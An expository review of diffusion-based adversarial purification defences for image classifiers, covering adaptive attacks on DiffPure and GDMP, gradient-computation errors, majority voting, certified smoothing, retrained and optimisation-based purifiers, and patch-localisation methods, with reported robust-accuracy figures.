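The adjoint figures come from 100 images and the others from 510. Du and colleagues attribute the lower clean accuracy in the surrogate row to the shortened denoising, so that row describes a slightly different purifier. Even so, the adjoint method was the slowest and weakest attack, and the surrogate achieved most of the exact attack's effect in under a quarter of the time.

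### The first corrections

In their 2023 re-evaluation, Lee and Kim used PGD with 200 steps and 20 EOT samples and found that DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.38% with the adjoint method to 46.84% with the surrogate. GDMP, the guided purifier, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. DISCO, a purifier that does not use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero with direct gradients.

This reversed DiffPure's earlier advantage over adversarial training. In the same tests, the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design kept 66.01% robust accuracy, 19 points more than DiffPure. Putting a diffusion purifier in front of a strong adversarially trained classifier lowered its robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

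Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack, the package Nie and colleagues had used, was weaker than plain PGD with EOT, leaving DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy instead of 46.84%. AutoAttack became the standard for testing adversarially trained classifiers, which, unlike DiffPure, give the same answer every time. Du and colleagues combined AutoAttack's method of choosing step sizes with exact gradients and 20 EOT samples and got 42.75%, within a point of plain PGD, so that method is probably not the cause of the weakness.

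DiffAttack came out the same year and reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, it left three classifiers with 28.13% to 32.81%, about 10 to 13 points less than Nie and colleagues had reported. Besides saving memory, Kang and colleagues changed what the attacker maximises:

L = L_cls + λ · average over t of w(t) · d(x_t, x′_t)

L_cls is the classifier's usual loss. In the added term, x_t is the image at step t of noising, x′_t is the partly denoised image at the same step of denoising, d is the distance between them, and w and λ are weights. Increasing this distance makes the purifier reconstruct the wrong image. The term also acts at many points along the chain, so part of the gradient reaches the input without passing through every layer.

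Later tests suggest that this extra term adds little. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) used exact gradients for both DiffAttack and a standard attack. Under a majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the same against both. On ImageNet the standard attack was stronger, reducing one classifier's accuracy to 32.81%, compared with 42.21% for DiffAttack. Du and colleagues took the images DiffAttack produced, purified each one 50 more times, and found 61.57% robust accuracy.

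Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) questioned EOT in *DiffHammer*. Some random runs of the purifier may be easy to fool and others nearly impossible, and gradients from the nearly impossible runs can cancel out the useful ones. DiffHammer therefore estimates which runs are vulnerable and gives their gradients more weight. According to the paper's slides, it saves time by first combining quick, approximate gradients from all the runs, then backpropagating the total through one representative purification, so only that one needs the full computation. The attack needs 10 to 30 iterations.

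DiffHammer's evaluation also uses a different measure of success. A real attacker can often resubmit an image, so the tests purify each image several times and count the attack as successful if any purification fails. DiffHammer's focus on vulnerable runs suits this measure because one failure is enough. When Kassis and colleagues reran DiffHammer with exact gradients, it beat the standard attack on DiffPure by this measure, leaving 10.16% robust accuracy instead of 17.19%. Under a majority vote, the two attacks differed by three images out of 256, and against GDMP, DiffHammer did clearly worse than the standard attack.

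### DiffBreak: steering the denoiser

Nie and colleagues expected a purifier to pull attacked images back towards natural ones. Kassis and colleagues quote a formula for this idea from earlier work. The probability that an input x becomes the purified image x̂ is roughly proportional to

p(x̂) · exp(−α‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α)))

Here p(x̂) is the probability of x̂ as a natural image, and the exponential favours results close to the input. At t* = 0.1, α is 0.896, and an 8/255 perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 3.5. The exponential then favours keeping the perturbation over removing it by a factor of about e⁵², so the purifier favours the clean image only if that image is more than e⁵² times as probable as the attacked one. Spread over the 3,072 pixel values, this is a factor of only 1.02 for each. Fine speckle across a smooth sky is probably improbable enough to meet this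 requirement, but gentle shading may not be.

Kassis and colleagues object that the purifier does not have the true p. It has a trained network that imitates it, and an attacker can exploit that network's mistakes as they would a classifier's. Their main theorem says that an attack following exact gradients does this automatically. Let Q(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong after purification:

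Q(x) = ∫ Pr(wrong | x̂) · p(x̂ | x) dx̂

The classifier's verdict on a given purified image, Pr(wrong | x̂), does not depend on what the attacker submitted. When the attacker differentiates with respect to x, only the other factor changes:

∇Q(x) = ∫ Pr(wrong | x̂) · ∇p(x̂ | x) dx̂

So the attacker makes progress only by changing which images the purifier tends to produce. They cannot compute ∇p directly, but they can rewrite the integral as an average over the purifier's random numbers. EOT then calculates the gradient by averaging ordinary gradients over many runs.

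The theorem is worded more strongly than its proof supports. It describes the attacker as modifying the denoiser's parameters, but the weights stay fixed and only the inputs change. The proof also uses nothing specific to diffusion, so it would apply to any differentiable random step before a classifier, even adding plain noise. The theorem still explains why DiffAttack's additional loss might be unnecessary, but it does not quantify how far a small perturbation can steer the output, which only experiments can show.

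Earlier experiments had understated this, partly because of programming errors. Kassis and colleagues found several, and measured their effects on a single CIFAR-10 image:

- The software that runs the purifier and the software that recomputes its steps rounded time values differently. The mismatch built up over the steps, and at t* = 0.1 the error was as large as the gradient itself.
- In GDMP, the input also affects the output through the guidance, and earlier code ignored that route. At GDMP's usual setting of 36 steps, the error was more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient.
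- DiffHammer's code purified in short steps but computed gradients as if the steps were twice as long, which again produced an error about the size of the gradient.
- Most researchers averaged over 10 to 20 random runs. The gradient kept getting steadier up to about 64.

With these errors fixed and each finished image purified once, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 48.05%, compared with the 62.11% Liu and colleagues had reported. GDMP's was 19.53%. Lee and Kim's surrogate had already brought DiffPure down to 48.28%, so exact gradients gained almost nothing in this test over an approximation that needs less compute. They helped more when the defence took a majority vote over ten runs, reducing robust accuracy to 39.45%, compared with 43.75% for the surrogate.

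### Retries and majority votes

Suppose an adversarial image fools the classifier in one purification out of five. A test with a single purification will usually record the defence as successful. But if the attacker can submit the image ten times, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Kassis and colleagues note that this situation is common. A login system may block someone after ten attempts, but a spam or phishing filter often keeps no record of earlier submissions, so the attacker can keep trying indefinitely.

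The defender can use the same arithmetic by purifying each submission several times and taking a majority vote. With eleven runs, the vote fails only if at least six of them are wrong:

Σ (from k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.012

That is about 1.2%. Retrying still helps the attacker, though much less. The chance that at least one submission succeeds is about 11% after ten tries and about 69% after a hundred.

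Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and that 0.2 is the failure rate for this image. The runs are independent if the purifier draws new random numbers every time. If it reuses a seed, every run gives the same answer, so ten tries succeed no more often than one and the vote fails 20% of the time. An average over many images can also mislead. If a fifth of the images always fail and the rest never do, neither retries nor votes make any difference. The vote formula also slightly overestimates the failure rate, since the correct class can win without a majority when the wrong answers are split among several classes.

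A vote helps only when most runs are correct. If purification fails on an image in 60% of runs, a majority vote over eleven runs fails about 75% of the time. An attacker who expects a vote will try to push the failure rate of individual runs above one half.

Kassis and colleagues measured both kinds of failure. On CIFAR-10 they used ten purifications per image and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, and on ImageNet they used eight purifications and the usual limit of 4/255. The last column of the table shows results for a different attack, which spreads smooth changes across the image.

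| Dataset and classifier | Purifier | Clean accuracy, one run | Robust accuracy if any failure counts | Robust accuracy, majority vote | Low-frequency attack, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | 89.06% | 17.19% | 39.45% | 3.13% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | GDMP | 91.80% | 7.03% | 16.80% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | 74.22% | 12.11% | 29.69% | 0.00% |
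| ImageNet, DeiT-S | DiffPure | 73.63% | 21.09% | 32.81% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | GDMP | 69.14% | 20.70% | 32.83% | 0.39% |

The "any failure" column counts an image as broken if it fails even once. The test purifies the image ten times after every attack step and stops at the first failure, so a 100-step attack allows up to 1,000 purifications. An image with a 1-in-200 chance of failing each time would have a more than 99% chance of being counted as broken, but an attacker who submitted it ten times would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. Clean accuracy comes from one run per image, so the table does not show how many unattacked images would fail under the same test.

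BPDA's results suggest that the way failures are counted matters. The attack left DiffPure with 32.81% robust accuracy when any failure counted, but 72.27% under a majority vote. Du and colleagues warn against recording an attack as successful the first time the defense fails. They found that the attack had made much less progress at that point than it did later, so the result was less stable. They instead save the finished image and test it separately.

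The same difference in counting probably explains why papers disagree about whether voting over several runs helps. In Kassis and colleagues' tests, a vote over 128 runs raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 35.16% to 47.72%. Lee and Kim saw no such gain from combining runs, and Du and colleagues saw a slight fall, from 45.69% with one run to 42.75% with 50. Kassis and colleagues' single-run figure counts every time the purifier failed by chance during the attack, and a vote removes those failures. Voting doesn't help against a finished image that fools the purifier in most runs. It does reliably improve clean accuracy, by four points in Du and colleagues' test.

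Voting adds fairly little time for small images, because a graphics processor can purify several copies at once. On an NVIDIA A100, purifying one copy of a CIFAR-10 image took 5.29 seconds, ten copies took 6.54 and 128 took 26.53. On ImageNet, one copy took about 7 seconds and eight took about 25.

### A perturbation that survives the vote

Ordinary attacks change each pixel separately, which tends to produce speckle. Kassis and colleagues reasoned that such changes are visible when large and easily lost in the purifier's noise when small. They therefore built a low-frequency attack, in which neighbouring pixels change together. They adapted it from UnMarker, an attack two of them had designed to remove watermarks.

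The attack passes the image through a series of filters. A filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and an ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere. Here every pixel has its own weights, which the attacker optimises along with a direct change δ to the image. Further weights reduce mixing between pixels of very different colour, so that edges stay sharp. If F is the whole series of filters, the attacker minimises

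ℓ(F(x + δ)) + c · max(LPIPS(x, F(x + δ)) − 0.05, 0)

The first term falls as the purified image moves towards a wrong label. The second is zero while the image is within an LPIPS distance of 0.05 of the original, and grows quickly beyond that. This perceptual limit replaces the usual per-pixel limit, so individual pixels can change by more than 8/255 if the result still looks similar.

Under a majority vote, the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to zero on all three ImageNet classifiers that Kassis and colleagues tested, and to about 3% on two CIFAR-10 classifiers. GDMP's accuracy never exceeded 0.39%. Each CIFAR-10 vote used 128 runs, so bad luck in a few runs cannot explain the result. Using an adversarially trained classifier with DiffPure did no better, with an accuracy of 0.78%.

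The formula for projection gives a plausible reason. Soft shading is common in photographs, so adding a little more makes an image hardly less probable, and the denoiser has little tendency to remove the added shading. DiffPure's weakness against colour shifts is consistent with this explanation.

The attack works under a different limit, so these results do not show that DiffPure has zero robustness against perturbations of 8/255. Whether the attack's limit is fair depends on whether people would notice the changes. Kassis and colleagues chose 0.05 because earlier studies had found it imperceptible, and they did not run their own user study. They also found that StAdv, an older attack that bends images slightly, defeated every purifier they tested but visibly damaged ImageNet photographs.

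### When the attacker has to guess the purifier

All these attackers had the purifier's weights, but a 2026 experiment in *Shared Vulnerabilities* shows that an attack built with a substitute purifier can also work. An attacker with full access to a classifier computed perturbations of up to 4/255 through a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then used them unchanged against other purifiers. They fooled the classifier behind DiffPure on 63.6% of 500 photographs, compared with 6.0% for ordinary PGD, which ignored purification, and 15.8% for BPDA through the same small purifier.

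The attack was plain PGD with five EOT samples. It took 2.3 minutes per image and needed no queries to the target. But the stand-in used the same noise level as DiffPure, so an attacker who guessed the noise level wrong might do worse.

The same experiment included a version of DiffBreak's attack with an LPIPS limit of 0.0258, about half the usual limit. It succeeded against DiffPure 53.0% of the time, less often than plain PGD at the same average LPIPS distance. The near-total success of the low-frequency attack may therefore depend on its higher LPIPS limit, access to the real purifier, or both.

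An attacker who can only submit images and see the model's outputs has a harder task. Kang and colleagues tried two such attacks, and DiffPure kept about 83% robust accuracy against both.

### What protection is left

Under the standard limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure still provides some robustness that the unprotected classifier lacks. Lee and Kim measured its robust accuracy at 46.84%, Du and colleagues at about 42%, and Kassis and colleagues at between 39% and 48%, depending on the number of votes. These figures are close, given that the groups used different code and two different classifiers.

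One explanation for the protection is projection, in which the purifier moves attacked images back among natural ones, where the classifier is reliable. Liu and colleagues instead think the protection comes mostly from randomness. Kassis and colleagues reject projection even more firmly, and attribute the robustness that remains under a majority vote to randomness.

Randomness can still protect a classifier when a vote over 128 runs makes its final answer nearly predictable. If each random run is weak in a different direction, an attacker who has to win the vote needs one perturbation that works in most runs at once, and that compromise is less effective in any single run. Liu and Wei's results fit this account. They found 23.7% robust accuracy against an attacker who could target one known run, well below the roughly 40% that remains when the attacker has to fool the average.

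That 23.7% is also the best evidence for something like projection, although shrinking small differences is a more modest effect than returning images to where they started. The shrinking is weak for changes that resemble normal variation between photographs, and the low-frequency attack appears to exploit this. Neither explanation is a reason to expect protection from an attacker who can make such changes.

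### How to test a purifier, and what it costs

The researchers agree on most of the procedure for testing a purifier. The attacker should know the purifier and use PGD with EOT and exact gradients, computed by checkpointing. Lee and Kim's surrogate is an acceptable substitute when memory or time is short, but the adjoint method and BPDA are not. Because small coding errors can ruin a gradient, the tester should compare the checkpointed gradient with one computed the ordinary way, on a case that fits in memory. Du and colleagues did this and found differences of around one part in a million. Kassis and colleagues checked that every recomputed step matched the original exactly.

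Ten EOT samples are a workable minimum on CIFAR-10, but Kassis and colleagues recommend at least 64 when accuracy matters. Du and colleagues ran the attack for 100 steps and found that its progress levelled off after about 20.

The finished images then need a separate test with new random numbers. Du and colleagues ran the same attack three times on 60 images. With one purification per image, robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 purifications per image, it ranged from 55.00% to 58.33%. A useful report would give the single-run figure, the majority vote, and the success rate for a stated number of retries, and would score clean images the same way. It should also include at least one attack without a per-pixel limit.

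With 256 images and a robust accuracy near 40%, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way, larger than many of the differences these papers discuss. Du and colleagues' ImageNet results, 22% and 34% for two classifiers, come from only 100 images each.

The samples are this small mainly because the attacks take so long to run. Du and colleagues needed about 18 minutes per CIFAR-10 image on modest hardware, and nine days for each full experiment on DiffPure. On ImageNet, Kassis and colleagues needed about 75 seconds on an A100 to compute one gradient over eight runs. They used 16 runs per step, so 100 steps would take about four hours per image. At that rate, 256 images would take roughly 44 days on one processor if no attack ended early. Saving the finished images avoids repeating that work. For a slower type of purifier, based on an energy model, Du and colleagues could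 retest a saved image in 27 seconds instead of 13 minutes.

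## Purifiers rebuilt to withstand such attacks

Researchers have tried three main ways to improve on DiffPure's robust accuracy of roughly 40% to 48% on CIFAR-10. The first, certified smoothing, guarantees that small perturbations cannot change the classifier's prediction, but the guarantee does not cover larger ones. The second retrains the diffusion model on attacked images. The third replaces the denoising run with a search for the most plausible clean image.

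### A vote with a proof

Certified smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker would have to move the image to change that answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and p_B the probability for the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ₂ length below

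R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

The proof looks for the worst possible classifier. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the length of δ. Of all the classifiers that choose the winning label with probability p_A before the shift, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the shift, its probability is

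Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With two classes, the label remains the most likely as long as this value stays above one half, which happens when ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). The formula for R gives the same limit when p_B = 1 − p_A. The argument holds regardless of how the classifier works or what the attacker knows.

The difficulty is that ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, solved this by putting a ready-made diffusion model in front of an unmodified classifier. They find the diffusion step with the right amount of noise from

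σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t

The diffusion model uses a scale of −1 to 1, which doubles σ, so noise with σ = 0.25 becomes 0.5. This gives α_t = 0.8 and a t* of about 0.14 on the standard schedule, close to DiffPure's setting for ImageNet.

The model then denoises the image in a single evaluation. The result is blurry but mostly faithful, whereas the full random sampler adds sharp details that may belong to a different object. Classifiers were more accurate on the blurry versions. The fresh noise the random sampler adds at each step seems to cause the lower accuracy, because a deterministic sampler with 35 evaluations did better than one-shot denoising. At σ = 1, it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%.

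Suppose σ is 0.25 and 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "panda". The true probability of that label might be slightly below 99%, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit, here 98.65% at 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9865) is about 2.21, the radius is 0.25 × 2.21, or about 0.55. Even if all 10,000 copies got that label, the limit would be only 99.93% and the radius 0.80. At this confidence level, the certified radius can be at most about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000.

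This ceiling explains the zeros in the table, which gives Carlini and colleagues' results on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the method labels correctly with at least the stated radius.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% | 0% |
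| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The best earlier method certified 57% of images at radius 0.5. Training the diffusion model on many noise levels helped, even though the defence uses only one. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labelled 72.3% of images denoised by a standard diffusion model and 60.1% of images denoised by a model trained only at that noise level.

These radii are small in practice. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, and changing each by just 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.52. The usual ImageNet test perturbation of 4/255 can have a length of 6.1. A patch can fall outside the guarantee even more easily, since switching just 16 values from black to white gives a length of 4.

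The theorem allows the classifier to be random, so it also covers DiffPure with a majority vote. At t* = 0.1, DiffPure's noise has a σ of about 0.17 on the 0 to 1 scale, and an 8/255 perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 norm ten times that. Certifying robustness at that distance would take more than 10²³ unanimous draws. Any protection DiffPure has at 8/255 must therefore come from how the actual models behave, which only attacks can measure.

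The number of draws also makes certification slow at ordinary radii. Carlini and colleagues' system processes 825 CIFAR-10 copies per second on an A100, so the 100,000 draws for one certificate take about two minutes. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer draws, but the method abstains when the vote is too close. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of photographs when it used 100 draws and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can also force abstentions by pushing an image almost to the edge of its certified radius.

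In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) try to get more accuracy from the same kind of guarantee by using the input to guide the denoising. They treat each step as a differentially private mechanism, which reveals only a limited amount about its exact input, and combine these limits into a robustness certificate. With one guidance strategy, the method improved both standard and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

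### Training the denoiser on attacked images

DiffPure's diffusion model is trained on clean photographs with added noise, but in use it receives attacked photographs with added noise. The attack's perturbation is still statistically detectable under the noise, so a network trained on noised attacked images could learn to remove it. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the diffusion model to do this, producing an "adversarial diffusion bridge model" that learns a path from the noised attacked image to the clean original.

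Let η be the perturbation and T the step where purification begins. Each training image is

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · e + c_t · η

c_t = α_T(1 − α_t) / (√α_t · (1 − α_T))

At step T, c_t equals √α_T, so the perturbation has the same contrast as the rest of the image. It shrinks to zero as t approaches 0. The network's training target is no longer e alone but

e + c_t / √(1 − α_t) · η

Subtracting a correct prediction therefore removes the noise and the perturbation together.

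The perturbations come from a three-step PGD attack on the classifier, computed through the denoiser. Li and colleagues hold t and e fixed while building each perturbation to avoid the extra computation of EOT. The classifier's weights do not change. Fine-tuning takes 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and the fine-tuned model also worked with classifiers that weren't used in fine-tuning.

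On CIFAR-10, ADBM had 47.7% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure. Li and colleagues used PGD with exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 EOT samples, which makes this one of the better-tested improvements. ADBM also outperformed DiffPure against attacks absent from its training, with robust accuracy of 49.6% compared with 44.3% under an ℓ₁ limit, which restricts the sum of all the changes, and 63.3% compared with 60.8% under an ℓ₂ limit. Its clean accuracy was 91.9%, half a percentage point below DiffPure's.

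The best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison was far ahead on the attack it had trained for, with 70.72% robust accuracy, but fell to 8.48% under the ℓ₁ attack. ADBM is also fast because it needs only one denoising step to reach an average robust accuracy of 52.8% over the three attacks, compared with 53.5% for five steps.

Li and colleagues also prove that the expected squared distance between the purified and clean images is at most a constant times the training loss. If the loss reached zero, purification would be perfect, but no denoiser can recover the noise exactly.

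Liu and colleagues developed a similar training method, ADDT, which also uses a classifier to create perturbations but reshapes them to look more like the random noise that diffusion models are trained to remove. They argue that researchers should measure the protection from such training separately from the protection from randomness.

### Much more noise, with a correction

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds far more noise than DiffPure and keeps the picture recognisable by steering the denoising towards the input. The preferred setting on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a t* of about 0.74 on the standard schedule, which leaves the image with only 6% of its contrast.

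Steering towards the input can copy the perturbation back into the image, which is why GDMP's guidance failed under adaptive attack. NADD (noise-amplified diffusion defence) therefore steers towards a point a short random distance from the input, between κ_min and κ_max. The guidance weakens as denoising proceeds and stops before the end, because robust accuracy was close to zero when it continued to the last step.

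On CIFAR-10, NADD had 90.22% clean accuracy and 59.52% robust accuracy under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim's purifier reached 55.82% robust accuracy in the same test, with eight diffusion runs per image. NADD needs one run and takes 1.08 seconds to purify an ImageNet photograph on an H100, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's method.

Nguyen and colleagues also report a record 44.23% on ImageNet, but measured it with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored 71.09% under AutoAttack, nearly 12 points more than under PGD, so the ImageNet figure is probably too high as well. They leave attacks tailored to NADD's correction for future work. With 38 steps, their theorem guarantees only a 0.5% chance that the image ends up farther away than κ_min, the inner edge of the ring.

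### Searching for the clean image

Optimisation-based purifiers treat the clean image as an unknown and adjust the input until it looks plausible. Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, proposed a version called AAOpt that also models the attack. It looks for the image x that minimises

−log p(x) − λ · log p_pert(x − x_adv)

where x_adv is the attacked input. The first term comes from a diffusion model and favours natural images. The other favours images that differ from the input by something that resembles an adversarial perturbation, and λ sets its weight. Its model, p_pert, learns from examples of attacks, so AAOpt gives up some of DiffPure's independence from the attacker's method.

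The same two researchers then tried to do without the attack model. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, combine denoised versions of the image made at different noise levels. The low-noise version supplies fine detail, and the high-noise version contains less of the perturbation. The version with two noise levels, TARO-2, repeats these steps, 20 times in the main CIFAR-10 tests:

1. Add a little noise to the current image and denoise it once, giving the fine estimate u_f.
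2. Add more noise to the same image and denoise it once, giving the coarse estimate u_c.
3. Compute the target u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c).
4. Move the image a small way towards the target, by a gradient step on the squared distance between them.

The guidance strength γ controls how the estimates combine. At γ = 0, the target is the coarse estimate, and at γ = 1 it is the fine one. Above 1, the target goes past the fine estimate, exaggerating how it differs from the coarse one. If a pixel is 0.40 in the coarse estimate and 0.50 in the fine one, the usual γ of 1.4 gives a target of 0.54. A γ above 1 can restore detail weakened by denoising, but it also amplifies any perturbation left in the fine estimate.

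Wesego and Rooshenas tested several values of γ against perturbations of up to 8/255. Robust accuracy was 73.56% at γ = 0.5, 85.93% at 1, 87.04% at 1.5 and 55.79% at 3. At γ = 1, the coarse estimate drops out of the target, so raising γ to 1.5, which brings in a second noise level, added only about a point. Most of the robustness measured here came from the repeated small updates, or from the difficulty of computing the attack's gradient through them.

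The benefit was larger against ℓ₂ perturbations of length 0.5, where accuracy rose from 63.40% at γ = 1 to 72.91% at γ = 2. Adding a loss term that penalises disagreement between the estimates raised accuracy to 89.05% at γ = 1.5. The running time is moderate, as five TARO-2 steps on a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images took 1.38 seconds on an A100.

### How far to trust these scores

The table shows the main CIFAR-10 results, all from Wesego and Rooshenas. TARO-2-AA is TARO-2 with AAOpt's attack model added.

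| Attack | Images per trial | TARO-2 | TARO-2-AA | AAOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with EOT, 8/255 | 512 | 88.27% | 86.91% | 85.12% |
| PGD with EOT, ℓ₂ length 0.5 | 512 | 69.21% | 88.19% | 86.40% |
| AutoAttack with EOT, full gradient | 128 | 71.09% | 87.50% | 85.54% |
| DiffBreak's low-frequency attack | 64 | not given | 90.10% | 85.41% |

The PGD attacks use a one-step approximation to the gradient through the purifier. When AutoAttack used the full gradient through the optimisation, TARO-2 lost 17 points and fell to 71.09%, below the 74.22% of Score-Opt, an older optimisation-based purifier. AutoAttack has been weaker than PGD against random purifiers in other tests, so 71.09% may still overstate TARO-2's robustness. Wesego and Rooshenas do not report PGD with the full gradient.

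They demonstrate themselves how much this matters. An optimisation-based purifier changes the image z by a step such as

z_new = z − h · ∇L(z)

where L is the purifier's loss and h the step size. An attacker needs to know how z_new changes with z, and the derivative is I − h · ∇²L(z), where I is the identity matrix. By default, the software library PyTorch treats ∇L(z) as a constant, which removes the last term and leaves only I. The attack then amounts to BPDA with the weak stand-in "output equals input". CLIPure, a purifier built on the image-and-text model CLIP, had reported scores of 91.1% and 88.0% for its two versions. Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing term, and both fell to zero.

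TARO also holds its target constant during each update, which could hide the denoiser from an attacker in the same way. Removing this feature lowered TARO-2's score only from 88.27% to 86.51%. However, that check used PGD with 20 EOT samples, the same setting as the main tests, so it is weak evidence of how TARO-2 would perform against a stronger attack.

The ℓ₂ result is another reason for doubt. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that TARO-2 struggles with ℓ₂ attacks because their distortions are smoother and more spread out. If so, many of the same distortions were available to the 8/255 attacker, who succeeded much less often. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only about 2.3/255, well within the 8/255 limit. The 8/255 attack therefore probably missed perturbations that would have worked.

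The low-frequency result would be the most important if it held up, because the same attack left a version of DiffPure with 0%. It rests on three trials of 64 images, and Wesego and Rooshenas do not specify whether the attack used the full gradient. With 64 images, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about seven points. The gap between TARO-2-AA and AAOpt under AutoAttack is only two or three images out of 128. Both methods rely on a model trained on attacks, so an attacker could look for perturbations to which this model assigns a low likelihood.

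Results for this type of purifier can vary widely, as they do for Score-Opt. Wesego and Rooshenas list 68.86% and 70.20% for its two versions, with the larger CIFAR-10 classifier and perturbations of up to 8/255. Li and colleagues had measured 13.28% for what appears to be the same method, using exact gradients and ten times as many attack steps.

The robust accuracies for AAOpt, TARO and NADD all come from the researchers who built these purifiers, including the re-run of AAOpt in the TARO paper. Wesego and Rooshenas list ADBM at 70.51% under BPDA, below DiffPure's 81.40%, but BPDA is too weak against diffusion purifiers to show which is better.

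## Patches and backdoor triggers: finding the region and inpainting it

The purifiers described so far deal mostly with faint perturbations spread over the whole image. Adversarial patches and visible backdoor triggers are strong but local, so they are suited to partial regeneration, which can replace the affected region completely and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Finding that region is the hard part. Several methods find it well enough to restore most of a classifier's or object detector's accuracy, but few of the tests include an attacker who seriously tries to mislead the search.

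### Why more noise is not enough

A patch can turn a black pixel white, a difference of 2 on the scale from −1 to 1. On the standard schedule, the noise at a single pixel doesn't match that difference until t* is about 0.4, when the image has lost more than half its contrast. Patches also contain shapes many pixels wide, which stay visible at higher noise levels. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, ran DiffPure on patched photographs at several noise levels. The patch was still there at t* = 0.5, and by 0.7 the scene had lost its structure.

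Another test used ImageNet photographs that an unprotected classifier had labelled correctly. With DiffPure in place, accuracy was 65.2% on the unattacked photographs and 10.5% when an attacker added a patch covering 5% of each image and used BPDA to account for the purifier.

Patches made without a purifier in mind are much more fragile. In *DiffPAD*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that DiffPure raised a classifier's accuracy on patched images from 4.7% to 74.3%, and that plain JPEG compression raised it to 74.9%. A patch can evidently stop working while still visible, probably because its effect depends on fine detail. But DiffPure also lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.9% to 76.4%. Against a grey-box attacker, then, the main advantage of regenerating only part of the image is that the rest stays unchanged.

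### Looking for what a diffusion model redraws badly

Wei and colleagues' method, DIFFender, finds the patch by comparing different reconstructions of the same image. It adds noise at t* = 0.5 and predicts the clean image twice, each time in a single denoising step. A text prompt guides one prediction, x_a, while the other, x_b, uses an empty prompt. The two agree over most of the photograph but differ where the patch is. DIFFender averages the difference over m = 3 pairs and applies a threshold to get the mask:

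M = Binarize( (1/m) · Σ (x_a − x_b) )

It then smooths the mask, widens it slightly and inpaints the region with Stable Diffusion. Wei and colleagues suggest that the predictions differ because a patch is unlike the photographs in the training data, or at least out of place in the scene.

The prompts can be ordinary words, such as "adversarial" for the search and "clean" for the inpainting. Wei and colleagues got better results by replacing the words with 16 adjustable vectors tuned on eight patched images. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 88.3% under AdvP, the attack used in those eight images, but only from 68.2% to 71.9% under LaVAN, a related attack. Much of the improvement was therefore specific to the attack used for tuning.

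Fu and colleagues' method, DiffPAD, looks for regions that a diffusion model cannot restore. It shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height, and the model then restores the full resolution. The patch changes much more than the rest of the photograph. To estimate the patch's size from this change, Fu and colleagues adapted the theorem that limits how far DiffPure can move an image. If x_adv is the patched image, x̂ the restored one, |A| the number of pixels in the patch and ε a limit on its strength, then with high probability

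‖x̂ − x_adv‖ ≤ 2ε|A| + C

where C does not depend on the patch. This upper limit grows in proportion to the patch's area, but the theorem does not show that the actual error does. The evidence for that is experimental. In tests with 25 images per attack, the best threshold for counting a pixel as changed rose roughly in line with the image's mean squared error E:

τ = 0.066 · E + 14.90

DiffPAD takes the number of pixels that differ by more than τ as the patch's area. It slides a square of that area over the image, finds the position where the square contains the most changed pixels, and inpaints that region. On average, the overlap between the estimated and true regions was 80% to 87% of the area they covered together.

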